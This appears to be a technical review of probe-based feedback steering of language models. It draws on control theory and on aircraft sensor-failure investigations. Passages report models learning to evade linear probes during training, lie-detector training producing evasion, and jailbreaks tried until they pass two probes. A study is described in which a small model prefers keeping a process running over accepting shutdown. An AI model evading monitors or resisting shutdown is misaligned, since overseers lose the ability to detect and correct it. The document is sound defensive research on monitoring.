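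One experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely than another. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the training favoured the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from either the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model to reproduce toxic comments, with and without a penalty for a high probe score:

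$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the text, and the second penalises activations that the probe classifies as toxic. The table gives the AUROC after training for the probes used in training, held-out probes from the original model, and new probes trained on the altered model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
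|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

About 22% to 23% of replies were toxic before training. DPO with probes reduced the toxic share substantially, and the probes remained accurate. Surprisingly, probe accuracy fell most when training used only the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing preferred replies by probe score rewards the model for keeping the difference that the probe measures.

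The penalty can lead to evasion more directly, because training can change the activations specifically to lower the probe's score. The single probe used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A new probe reached 0.973, so the activations still contained the information, but apparently in slightly different directions. The penalty also did little to reduce toxicity, so in this experiment it made the probe less accurate for little benefit.

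These results are weaker than they look in the table. The researchers ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. After DPO, only 11% to 15% of replies were toxic, which leaves few positive cases for estimating an AUROC unless the test set is large. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a developer can easily label new examples and train a new probe. That would be much harder for deception, where a developer may need the probe because the text looks honest.

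The old threshold may also stop working, as it can after any model update. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless replies but kept their order. If so, an alarm using the old threshold would miss more toxic replies until the developer reset the threshold.

Wehner and Fritz also review a 2025 study in which Gupta and Jenner found that models could learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes using attention or the highest token score were more robust. In another study they review, Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup. So training against a probe doesn't always make it unreliable, but a developer shouldn't assume that a particular probe will keep working.

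### Keeping the reading valid

Moving activations only through combinations that occur naturally can limit intervention-induced shift. Activations for related inputs often lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, and manifold steering follows this surface instead of pushing in a straight line. Suppose the activations for the hours of the day lie on a circle, with midnight at (1, 0) and noon at (−1, 0). A straight push from midnight to noon passes through (0, 0), which represents no hour. Following the circle through the morning hours instead takes the activation through (0, 1), which represents six in the morning.

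Bigelow and colleagues found this kind of structure in their story experiment. As a story progressed, the model's activations followed fairly smooth paths along a surface where similar emotions were close together. In the earlier toy example, following the surface means lowering both numbers together, which keeps the reading equal to the state. But a designer has to estimate the surface from examples. Staying on it also doesn't guarantee that the activation suits the context, as the swapped confidence activations showed.

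Using smaller edits is simpler. With Gemma, an edit of about 6% of the activation's length changed the stated confidence and still passed the cosine and length checks. A small edit also keeps the activation closer to the examples the probe was trained on. But later layers may cancel it, as in the story experiment, and editing eight layers in response makes the total intervention much larger. The designer should therefore measure the combined effect of all the edits as well as the size of each one.

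The controller can also leave some readings unused so that the operator can check its edits against them. But an edit may also affect a separate probe at the same layer. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes, each on different examples, and the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. If two probes have that similarity and weight vectors of equal length, an edit along the first vector that lowers the first probe's score by 2 also lowers the second's by 0.5, whether or not the behaviour changes.

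A designer can remove this direct effect by reading a second direction perpendicular to the edit, but the second reading can also be wrong. In the toy example, $x_2$ still reads 2 after the edit, although the state has fallen to 1.4. This error is usually safer than a reading of 0, because it makes the controller push too long instead of stopping too early. If the two readings disagree, the operator at least knows that the edit has broken their usual relationship.

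Readings taken before the activation reaches the first edit, as in CLABS, avoid the edit's direct effect. The operator can use them to judge whether the text still needs steering, but not to see what the latest edit did inside the model. The operator can also run the finished text through an unedited copy of the model and take the reading there, much as McKenzie and colleagues did with the irrelevant openings. This requires a second run, and steering still shaped the text, but the measurement includes no edited activations.

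A developer cannot tell from these readings alone whether they are accurate under steering. The developer has to collect answers at each strength the controller will use, judge the behaviour from the answers or their consequences, and measure how often the reading is wrong. If the error rates are much worse than on unsteered answers, the developer can fit a new threshold or probe to the steered answers. The developer has to measure the error rates again after any change to the steering, because the new intervention may produce a different shift.

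## What control theory says about feedback from imperfect sensors

Engineers have long built feedback loops around flawed sensors. Developers can use control theory to work out which kinds of sensor error a loop absorbs and which it turns into errors in the system itself, but they can't use it to check whether a deception probe is accurate.

### A sensor with a constant bias

Suppose a controller tries to hold a state $x$ at 0, using a sensor that returns $x + b$, where $b$ is a constant bias. At each step, it subtracts a multiple $K$ of the reading, called the gain:

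$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,(x(t) + b)$$

If the state starts at 10, the bias is 2 and the gain is 0.5, the first reading is 12 and the state falls to 4. It then goes to 1, −0.5 and −1.25, and eventually settles at −2, where the reading is 0, so the controller stops correcting.

Adding $b$ to both sides of the equation shows that each step multiplies the reading by $1 - K$. For any gain between 0 and 2, the reading shrinks towards 0 and the state settles at $-b$. The gain changes only how fast the state gets there. If a model update raised all of a probe's scores by 2, a feedback controller using the probe would push the model 2 units too far at every stable gain.

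Feedback is much better at correcting disturbances. If something outside the loop adds 3 to the state at every step, the state settles at $-b + 3/K$. The $3/K$ term is a steady-state error like the one in the cruise-control example. A higher gain reduces it, and integral action removes it.

But integral action removes only the error that appears in the reading. With a bias of 2, a gain of 1 and the same disturbance, the reading settles at 3 and the state at 1. Adding integral action brings the reading to 0 and the state to −2, so the true error doubles even though the reading shows none. The integral term in PID Steering, from Nguyen and colleagues, also corrects only measured error. The leaky version in CLABS reduces that error without removing it, as Eshraghi and colleagues prove for a simplified model of steering. To find the bias, an operator has to compare the readings with other evidence,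 such as people's judgments of the finished answers.

### Noise, scale and delay

Random errors do less harm than a bias because they partly cancel over time. If the sensor has independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the state in the simple loop ends up with a variance of

$$\frac{K}{2-K}\,\sigma^2$$

Sensor noise makes the controlled quantity vary, with a variance one third that of the noise at a gain of 0.5 and three times that of the noise at a gain of 1.5. A designer with a noisy probe can therefore use a low gain, although the loop will then respond more slowly to real changes. A low gain helps less if the errors persist from one token to the next, because a long run of similar errors acts like a bias.

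A scale error changes the effective gain. If the sensor returns $1.3x$, the loop behaves as if its gain were $1.3K$. The state still settles at 0 as long as the loop remains stable, but a gain of 1.6, which would be stable with an accurate sensor, becomes 2.08, and the state oscillates with growing amplitude.

Delay also makes high gains unstable. If the controller uses the reading from one step earlier, the loop without bias becomes

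$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,x(t-1)$$

Solutions that grow or shrink by a constant factor $z$ per step satisfy $z^2 - z + K = 0$. The loop is stable only if both roots of this equation are smaller than 1 in size. The roots multiply to $K$, so this is impossible when the gain $K$ is 1 or more, but it holds for any gain between 0 and 1. One step of delay therefore halves the range of stable gains, from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 1.

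With a gain of 1.2 and no delay, a state that starts at 10 goes to −2, 0.4 and −0.08. With one step of delay, it goes to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, because the controller corrects the previous step's error. Longer delays reduce the gain limit for stability further, to about 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten.

A reading from text the model has already generated avoids the direct effect of the steering edit, but it arrives later. If a controller scores the text only after every ten tokens but adjusts the steering at every token, it may need a much lower gain than one that reads every token. The exact limits apply only to this simple loop, in which every adjustment permanently changes the state.

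### When an edit moves the reading more than the state

The simple loop also assumes that each push changes the reading and the state by the same amount. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a set of tests for internal estimates that guide interventions, gives a formula that drops this assumption. Suppose an edit of size 1 changes the reading by $g_{\text{read}}$ and the state by $g_{\text{state}}$. After $n$ steps, the true error (the target minus the state) is

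$$e_n = p^n\,\hat e_0 - m_0 - \rho\,(1-p^n)\,\hat e_0$$

$$p = 1 - K g_{\text{read}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{g_{\text{state}} - g_{\text{read}}}{g_{\text{read}}}$$

Here $\hat e_0$ is the error according to the first reading, and $m_0$ is the initial state minus that reading. If $K g_{\text{read}}$ is between 0 and 2, the reading converges and the first term vanishes, but the other two terms can remain.

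The formula reproduces the result of the earlier example, in which a feature read only $x_1$ while the state was $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$. The reading and the state both started at 2, so $m_0$ is 0. Each unit of edit changed the reading by 1 and the state by 0.3, so $\rho$ is −0.7. With a target of 0, $\hat e_0$ is −2, and the true error converges to −1.4.

The formula is exact only when the reading and the state respond linearly. To test it on a nonlinear system, Erramilli trained twelve small transformers to calculate a number from two yes-or-no inputs, then edited their activations after the first of two blocks over 15 steps. The predicted errors correlated with the actual ones at 0.952 and had the right sign in 96% of conditions. After a simple adjustment to each model's predictions, fitted on the other eleven models, the predictions were off by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.302 for predictions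 from the starting mismatch alone and 0.367 for those from the speed of convergence alone.

Erramilli also proves that, for linear readings, a controller needs accuracy only at the starting point and along the directions of the edit. This result is less useful over a whole answer, because steering changes the words the model writes, and those words can change activations in other directions.

### Designing the observer and the controller separately

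The separation principle describes when one team could build the most accurate probe possible, another could design a controller for perfect readings, and the two parts would work together without loss. In *Revisiting the separation principle in stochastic control*, Georgiou and Lindquist describe it as splitting the design into a control problem with a known state and an estimation problem. They add that several derivations from the past 50 years overlook subtle difficulties.

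The standard case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer knows the linear equations that govern the system and the sensor, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the controller minimizes a sum of squared errors and squared control inputs. The best estimator is then the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new reading according to their uncertainties.

Suppose the filter predicts a state of 10 with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 returns 14. The reading gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 13.2, with a variance of 0.8. If the controller had also pushed the state down by 5, the prediction would be 5, the reading 9 and the estimate 8.2, but the variance would still be 0.8. The push changes the estimate but not its uncertainty, because the designer knows exactly what the push does.

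The best controller therefore treats the estimate as if it were the true state, a property called certainty equivalence. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) points out that separation in a linear system doesn't require Gaussian noise, although the best estimator is no longer linear without it. Separation depends more on control leaving the estimation error unchanged.

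In an influential 1974 theorem, Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed that certainty equivalence requires this condition. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample. Its sensor returns nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even ones. At the first step, the best estimate is 0, so the certainty-equivalent push is also 0. A nonzero push would change how much the next sign reveals, but a push of 0 is also the best choice for learning from that sign. The condition is therefore sufficient for certainty equivalence in their setting, but not always necessary.

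A steering system satisfies these conditions only roughly, if at all. Developers can use their own models' weights to calculate what an edit does to a particular activation, but the model's response isn't linear. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, for example, linearizes the model around a representative, unsteered sequence of activations, so the approximations should become less accurate as steering or an unusual prompt moves activations away from that sequence.

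### When a push changes the accuracy of the reading

The condition about estimation error is harder to satisfy. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) describes what happens when it is not met. In the paper, a control has a "dual effect", a term from the control theorist Feldbaum, if it affects the estimation as well as the state.

In a simulated two-step problem, a controller tried to keep a state near 0 using an actuator of uncertain strength. In one case, the expected strength was −0.5, with a variance of 0.5. A certainty-equivalent controller treated −0.5 as exact and made a first push of 5.30, for an average loss of 17.2. The best first push was 2.46, with a loss of 12.5. A large push through an actuator of unknown strength makes the next state very uncertain, so the controller should be cautious.

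In another case, the actuator's expected strength was 0. The certainty-equivalent controller did nothing at first, because on average a push would have no effect, and the loss was 24.1. The best first push was 1.67, which reduced the loss to 17.6 because the controller could learn the actuator's strength from the result and use it at the second step. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this probing. Their algorithm for balancing caution and probing did well in this case, but simpler methods often matched or beat it in the others, so a more sophisticated controller isn't always better.

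Both considerations apply to steering, because the same vector can affect one prompt much more than another. Before steering more strongly, the controller could apply a brief, weak push to measure how much the current answer responds. However, a push can also make the reading less accurate, as the measured shifts in steered activations suggest, so this test may reveal less than it would in an ordinary system.

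The two-number example shows why the dual effect applies to edited activations. Before any edit, the reading equals the state. Suppose that each unit of edit changes the reading by 1 but changes the state by an amount that varies between prompts, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the change were always 0.3, a designer could correct for it. Because it varies, the estimate of the state has a standard deviation of 0.4 after an edit of 2, and 1.2 after an edit of 6. The estimation error depends on the size of the edit, so the designer can no longer assume that an estimator and a controller designed separately will work well together.

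If the state starts at 2, a certainty-equivalent controller would use the average response and push by 2/0.3, or about 6.7. The expected squared error after a push of $u$ is

$$(2 - 0.3u)^2 + (0.2u)^2$$

This reaches its minimum of 1.23 at a push of about 4.6, compared with 1.78 for the larger push. The certainty-equivalent controller pushes 44% too hard, even though its first reading was perfect and it used the correct average response.

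### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Even when the separation principle holds, the resulting controller can be fragile. Engineers measure a controller's robustness by its margins, which are the amounts by which the real system can differ from the designer's model before the loop becomes unstable. An optimal linear controller with perfect access to the state has generous guaranteed margins. For example, it stays stable if the actuator has only 60% of its assumed strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

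Doyle proved this with an example that has only two state variables. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength as a multiple of the assumed strength. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d + f - 4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

The number $f$ grows as the designer penalises errors in the state more heavily, and $d$ grows as the assumed disturbances become larger relative to the sensor noise. If both are 10, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is more than 1% stronger or 8% weaker than assumed. Larger values of $f$ and $d$ can make this stable range arbitrarily small, even though every one of these controllers is optimal for the designer's model.

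Estimator-based controllers can be robust, but the proof shows that optimality alone doesn't guarantee it, so engineers have to test the margins of each design. Doyle suggested designing the filter for extra, fictitious noise, which deliberately makes it less than optimal. This can restore some robustness but reduces accuracy.

These percentages don't carry over to language models, but no developer knows a steering vector's effect to within 1% on every prompt. A loop that performs well at its intended strength could therefore fail when steering affects an answer more than usual. A developer can test for this by making the steering stronger and weaker than intended and by delaying the readings, then checking whether the steering oscillates or the answers get worse.

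### Keeping the system where its sensor works

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) studies a learned program that estimates a car's position from camera images. This sensor resembles a probe more closely than a thermometer does. It is accurate near the places in its training data and less accurate elsewhere. If a bad estimate makes the controller steer the car away from those places, the next estimate may be worse.

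The researchers put a limit on each half of this cycle. Let $\delta$ be the distance from the training data and $\varepsilon$ the size of the sensor's error. Then

$$\varepsilon \le R + S\,\delta, \qquad \delta \le D + \varphi\,\varepsilon$$

$R$ is the largest error on the training data, and $S$ is how fast the error can grow with distance. $D$ is how far the planned route would take the car from the training data even with a perfect sensor, and $\varphi$ is how far each unit of sensor error can push it away. Combining the two limits gives

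$$\delta \le \frac{D + \varphi R}{1 - S\varphi}$$

as long as $S\varphi$ is less than 1 and the result stays within the region where the designer measured $S$.

Suppose $R = 0.1$, $S = 0.5$ and $D = 0.2$. With a controller for which $\varphi = 1$, the car stays within 0.6 of its training data and the sensor's error stays below 0.4. With a more sensitive controller, for which $\varphi = 1.8$, the limit on distance rises to 3.8, so the guarantee no longer applies if the designer tested the sensor only up to a distance of 1. At $\varphi = 2$ there is no limit, because one unit of drift can cause half a unit of sensor error, which can cause another unit of drift.

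Dean and colleagues prove that, for one class of systems, such limits can't be relaxed in general, even though they assume the worst at every step. If $S\varphi$ reaches 1, some pattern of sensor error within the limit prevents the system from settling at its target.

A driving simulator experiment also tested the idea, with two ways of estimating position from dashboard images. A robust controller that respected the limits kept the car close to the training data. Two standard controllers, one of them LQG, treated the estimates as ordinary sensor readings and drove the car away from the training data until the estimates failed.

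A designer of a steering system could follow the same approach by measuring how quickly a probe's error grows as edits get larger, then restricting the controller to edits that keep the error acceptable. It would help to use lower gains, limit the total size of the edits, and stop steering and block the answer when activations leave the tested region. The controller would then maintain persistence, which the designer would otherwise have to assume.

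The mathematical guarantee is much harder to transfer. Dean and colleagues assume that the designer knows the system's linear equations and can measure its true position during training. Researchers have no comparable measurement of whether a model intends to deceive. The method also needs dense samples around each training point. With ten sample positions along each direction, a state with four numbers needs 10,000 samples, while an activation with 4,000 numbers would need $10^{4000}$. A designer could sample only the few directions that the controller edits, but later text would still move the activation in other directions.

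The researchers also point out that data collected with one controller may not represent what the sensor encounters under another. This is another reason to remeasure a probe's error rates whenever the steering changes.

### A transformer with a known internal state

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, August 2026) directly tested whether worse readings lead to worse control. This is difficult with an ordinary language model because nobody knows the true value of a property such as harmful intent. Erramilli instead trained a small transformer on sequences from two hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and affects which symbols appear. For example, a machine might be working or broken, and show a warning light more often when it is broken. From the lights seen so far, one can calculate exactly how likely the machine is to be broken.

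The transformer predicted symbols from two such processes at once, about as well as is theoretically possible. For each process, Erramilli calculated the exact belief an ideal observer would hold, expressed as log-odds, where a probability of 50% is 0 and a probability of 90% is about 2.2. A linear probe recovered the belief about the first process almost perfectly from the activations, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

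Erramilli then built ten observers, including the exact belief, the probe, and versions that were noisy, coarse or based only on the latest symbol. Each supplied readings to the same controller, which used the same kind of edit to move the first belief to a target. Less accurate observers generally produced larger control errors. The rank correlation between observer error and control error was 0.95, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

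However, the probe sometimes led to slightly better control than the exact belief did, even though the exact belief was correct by definition. Erramilli suggests that this is because the controller edits the belief as the transformer represents it, which the probe may match more closely. An observer that is slightly wrong about the world can therefore be a better sensor for a particular model than an exact one.

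In the second test, Erramilli checked for side effects by mixing half of the second belief into the reading and half of its direction into the edit, so the controller measured and moved a blend of the two beliefs.

| Measure | No control | Mixed reading and edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the target belief | 25.02 | 4.81 |
| Movement of the unrelated belief | 0.037 | 0.079 |

The mixed controller removed 81% of the squared error in the target belief, leaving an error not far from the 3.56 that remained with a perfect reading and a clean edit. But the movement of the unrelated belief more than doubled. A developer who measured only the target would have judged the controller successful. This test changed both the observer and the actuator, so it doesn't show how much of the extra movement came from the bad reading. The result shows that a side effect can go unnoticed, but the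 movement was too small in absolute terms to show that this one was serious.

The ten-observer test supports the idea that better readings lead to better control, but it is weak evidence about large models. The transformer was small, the target was a single number with an exact definition, and a linear probe could read it almost perfectly. Erramilli also deliberately created most of the differences in accuracy. Real probes may all have the same blind spot, and then ranking them by accuracy on ordinary text wouldn't reveal which one works best in a control loop. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much error is acceptable, because the observers could keep the same order even if all of them controlled the model badly.

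Erramilli also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, but without a feedback loop. Erramilli edited the model along one direction at each of eight layers and measured how the edits changed the balance between refusing and complying at the first word of an answer. A simple map that added up the effects of the edits explained 98.3% of the variation on new combinations of edits and new prompts. These edits had a strength of 0.75, between the strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 used to fit the map. The result suggests that developers can predict the immediate effect of moderate edits in a model of this size, but the experiment didn't test whether a probe stays accurate while a controller repeatedly edits the model over a whole answer.

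## Sensor failures in aircraft and the safeguards that carry over

Airliners rely on sensors that occasionally fail, and investigators publish detailed reports when a failure leads to an accident. The accidents below involved a design that relied on one sensor, a filter that missed some bad readings, and a handover of control that the crew could not manage. The usual engineering protections against such failures may also suit systems that steer language models.

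### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down at high angles by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

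On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) records in *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, led the investigation, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) states that the left sensor read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches. Using those switches reset MCAS, so it could push the nose down again five seconds later. Near the end, the first officer pulled the control column with a force of up to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and still could not hold altitude.

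During development, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds, and that repeated activations would be no worse than one because pilots would fully correct each of them. On the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing had also raised MCAS's limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6° to 2.5°, but its simulator tests of unwanted activations covered only 0.6°.

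A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands triggered by one faulty sensor, while French and American investigators criticised their report. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. A calibration error in the first crash and a probable bird strike in the second led to the same dangerous behaviour because MCAS acted on a single sensor's readings, whatever had made them wrong.

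The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the redesign of MCAS in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time, it switches off for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. After responding once to a high angle, it can't act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. The software also limits each command so that pilots can counter it with the control column alone.

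Many commenters on the proposal wanted a third sensor, so that if one failed, MCAS could keep working by relying on the two that agreed. The FAA replied that a system has to survive a single failure only if the aircraft needs it to fly and land safely. Its tests showed that the 737 MAX was safe without MCAS, so comparing two sensors to detect a disagreement was enough.

Comparing the sensors still misses some failures, because an error of less than 5.5° doesn't trigger the shutdown and two sensors that fail in the same way give matching readings. The FAA tested sensors offset by up to 5.5° and found the design safe. If both sensors failed identically, the limits on MCAS would still protect the aircraft, because MCAS would push the nose down only once and the pilots could correct it.

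### Qantas 72: three channels and a filter

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how this happened even though two of the aircraft's three units supplying flight data worked normally throughout. The third intermittently sent false values, or spikes, and marked some of them as valid. Many of the spikes were probably values of one quantity sent under another quantity's label.

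The flight computers compared all three angle-of-attack values. When the values agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed clearly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for isolated spikes, but when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the resulting forces threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, less severe pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

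The aircraft had enough good sensors to detect the fault, so a fourth might not have helped. The weakness was in the rule for combining the readings. The ATSB found that the designers had not fully considered frequent spikes, just as Boeing had not properly assessed repeated activations. Developers of a steering system should therefore test it with recurring faults, including faults spaced at the intervals at which its filters reset. For example, a controller that has ignored a sudden jump in a probe's score for ten tokens should check the score again before accepting the next value.

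### Air France 447: a handover that failed

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

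The autopilot correctly stopped using unreliable readings, but the handover left a surprised crew with a difficult task at high altitude and less protection than usual. The FAA's argument for letting MCAS switch off depends on the aircraft being safe afterwards. The Air France accident shows why designers have to test whether it is safe with the people who will take over.

The stall warning also failed. Its designers had programmed it to reject angle-of-attack values when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such speeds. The stalled aircraft slowed below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, the warning started again, which could have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

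### Independent sensors

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a second angle-of-attack sensor is a second detector for the same property. Its value depends on how often both detectors fail at once. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful answers. If the misses are independent, only 1% of harmful answers get past both. If a shared cause makes both miss 2% of harmful answers and their other misses are independent, about 2.7% get past both. If they always miss the same answers, the second detector catches nothing that the first one missed.

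Two probes on the same activations can both be wrong for many of the same reasons. Their training examples may contain the same misleading pattern, and a model update or steering edit may shift both scores. Training the probes on different examples removes only some of these causes. If three probes all rely on question marks, they would outvote a detector that does not.

A classifier that reads the finished text avoids some of these problems. A steering edit can affect it only by changing the text, and an update to the main model does not change the classifier's weights. The best evidence that the two methods complement each other is Google's test on cyberattack prompts, in which a probe combined with a language model had a lower estimated error than either alone. But a text classifier trained on the same badly labeled examples could repeat the probe's mistakes. Text classifiers also help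 least with deception that looks honest in writing, and catching such deception is one of the main reasons to read activations.

The designer also has to decide what to do when the detectors disagree. MCAS now activates only when its sensors agree, which prevents many false activations but means that one broken sensor disables it. A language-model system could likewise steer only when both detectors fire, and send the answer to a reviewer when only one does. Blocking whenever either detector fires would miss fewer harmful answers, but two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless answers could then block up to 2% of them.

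Disagreement is harder to define for probes than for aircraft sensors. Two vanes measure the same angle in the same unit, so a difference of 5.5° has a clear meaning. Two probes may have different scales and slightly different definitions of harm, so a developer has to calibrate their scores before comparing them. Probes also face deliberate attacks. The FAA could treat simultaneous, matching damage to both sensors as very unlikely because bird strikes are accidental, but someone writing a jailbreak can keep trying prompts until one gets past both probes.

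### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check asks whether a reading comes from conditions in which the sensor works. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose using an SAE to recognise inputs that are unfamiliar to a model. They expect such inputs to activate more features, especially rare ones, and to produce larger reconstruction errors. Their "energy score" combines both signs:

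$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on half of the training examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 per unit of strength. An activation with twice the median squared error and that rare feature at a strength of 0.5 scores 2 + 2.3 = 4.3.

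The researchers tested the idea with typing errors. They trained a small model only on correctly spelled stories, then gave it text with a growing share of misspelled words. When every word was misspelled, almost 30% more features were active than on clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, misspelling 5% of the words in test questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the errors increased. The researchers also report that SAEs flag successful jailbreaks as unfamiliar.

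A probe can read an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. A harmless question full of spelling mistakes may get a high energy score even though a harm probe classifies it correctly. The probe may also miss a harmful request that gets a low score because it is written in ordinary English. Developers therefore need to measure whether the probe's error rate rises with the energy score before they use the score to overrule the probe.

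Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested a check that directly controls steering. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, and improved its image classification by amplifying the SAE features active on each image. Their gate skips steering if the SAE reconstructs the activation badly, as measured by the fraction of variance unexplained:

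$$\mathrm{FVU}(h) = \frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}$$

The average activation is $\mu$. One SAE was trained on three image collections and applied to six others. The table shows accuracy on four of those six with the strictest gate, which was set to pass 90% of the calibration images.

| Images | No steering | Steering without gate | Steering with gate | Share steered with gate |
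|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54.2% |

The gate prevented the large losses on aircraft and scenes by turning steering off almost completely, but it also lost the improvement on objects. On satellite images, it allowed steering in just over half of cases and did slightly worse than having no gate, so reconstruction error was a poor guide there. Looser gates brought accuracy on those images back to about the unsteered level.

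The overall error can also be small when the one direction that a probe needs has been lost, so the toy activation from the first section could easily pass such a gate. The results for CLIP may not hold for language models, where steering affects later tokens.

A designer must also decide what the system does with a reading that fails the check. If the system discards it, the alarm can go silent in an extreme case, as it did on the Air France flight when the airspeed reading was very low. If a prompt produces activations so unusual that the reading is rejected, the system should use another detector rather than assume the prompt is harmless.

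### Limited authority

A designer can limit a language-model controller's authority by restricting how far it can move an activation, for how many tokens, and how often. The activation cap on the Assistant Axis limits the first of these by pushing an activation only as far as a chosen floor. A stricter approach is to apply the smallest edit that works and check its effect before accepting it.

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested this on a very small model. In written scenarios, the model chose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. If a classifier detected a shutdown scenario and the model preferred to keep running, the system tried edits of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of the activation's length. It accepted the first edit that changed the preferred answer to shutdown, kept the combined probability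 of the two valid answers at 50% or higher, and lowered that probability by no more than two percentage points. The probability limits guard against edits that seem to work only because they disrupt the model's output.

The procedure changed no decisions in the 96 held-out scenarios that did not involve shutdown, although the classifier wrongly flagged eight of them. In the 96 that did involve shutdown, it switched only two answers, each only when the options appeared in one of the two possible orders. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the procedure is cautious than that it is useful. The procedure would also be much harder to apply to long answers, because a developer can read the probability of a one-word choice directly but would have to generate and judge several versions of an essay.

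Developers can't set one limit for edits in all directions, because the right limit depends on the direction. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows this by comparing ways of steering a vision model and reconstructing images to show the effects. As the edits became stronger, one method caused severe colour changes and other artefacts, while a method that combined SAE features changed the images more gradually. This was a visual comparison of examples, so it gives no safe numerical limit.

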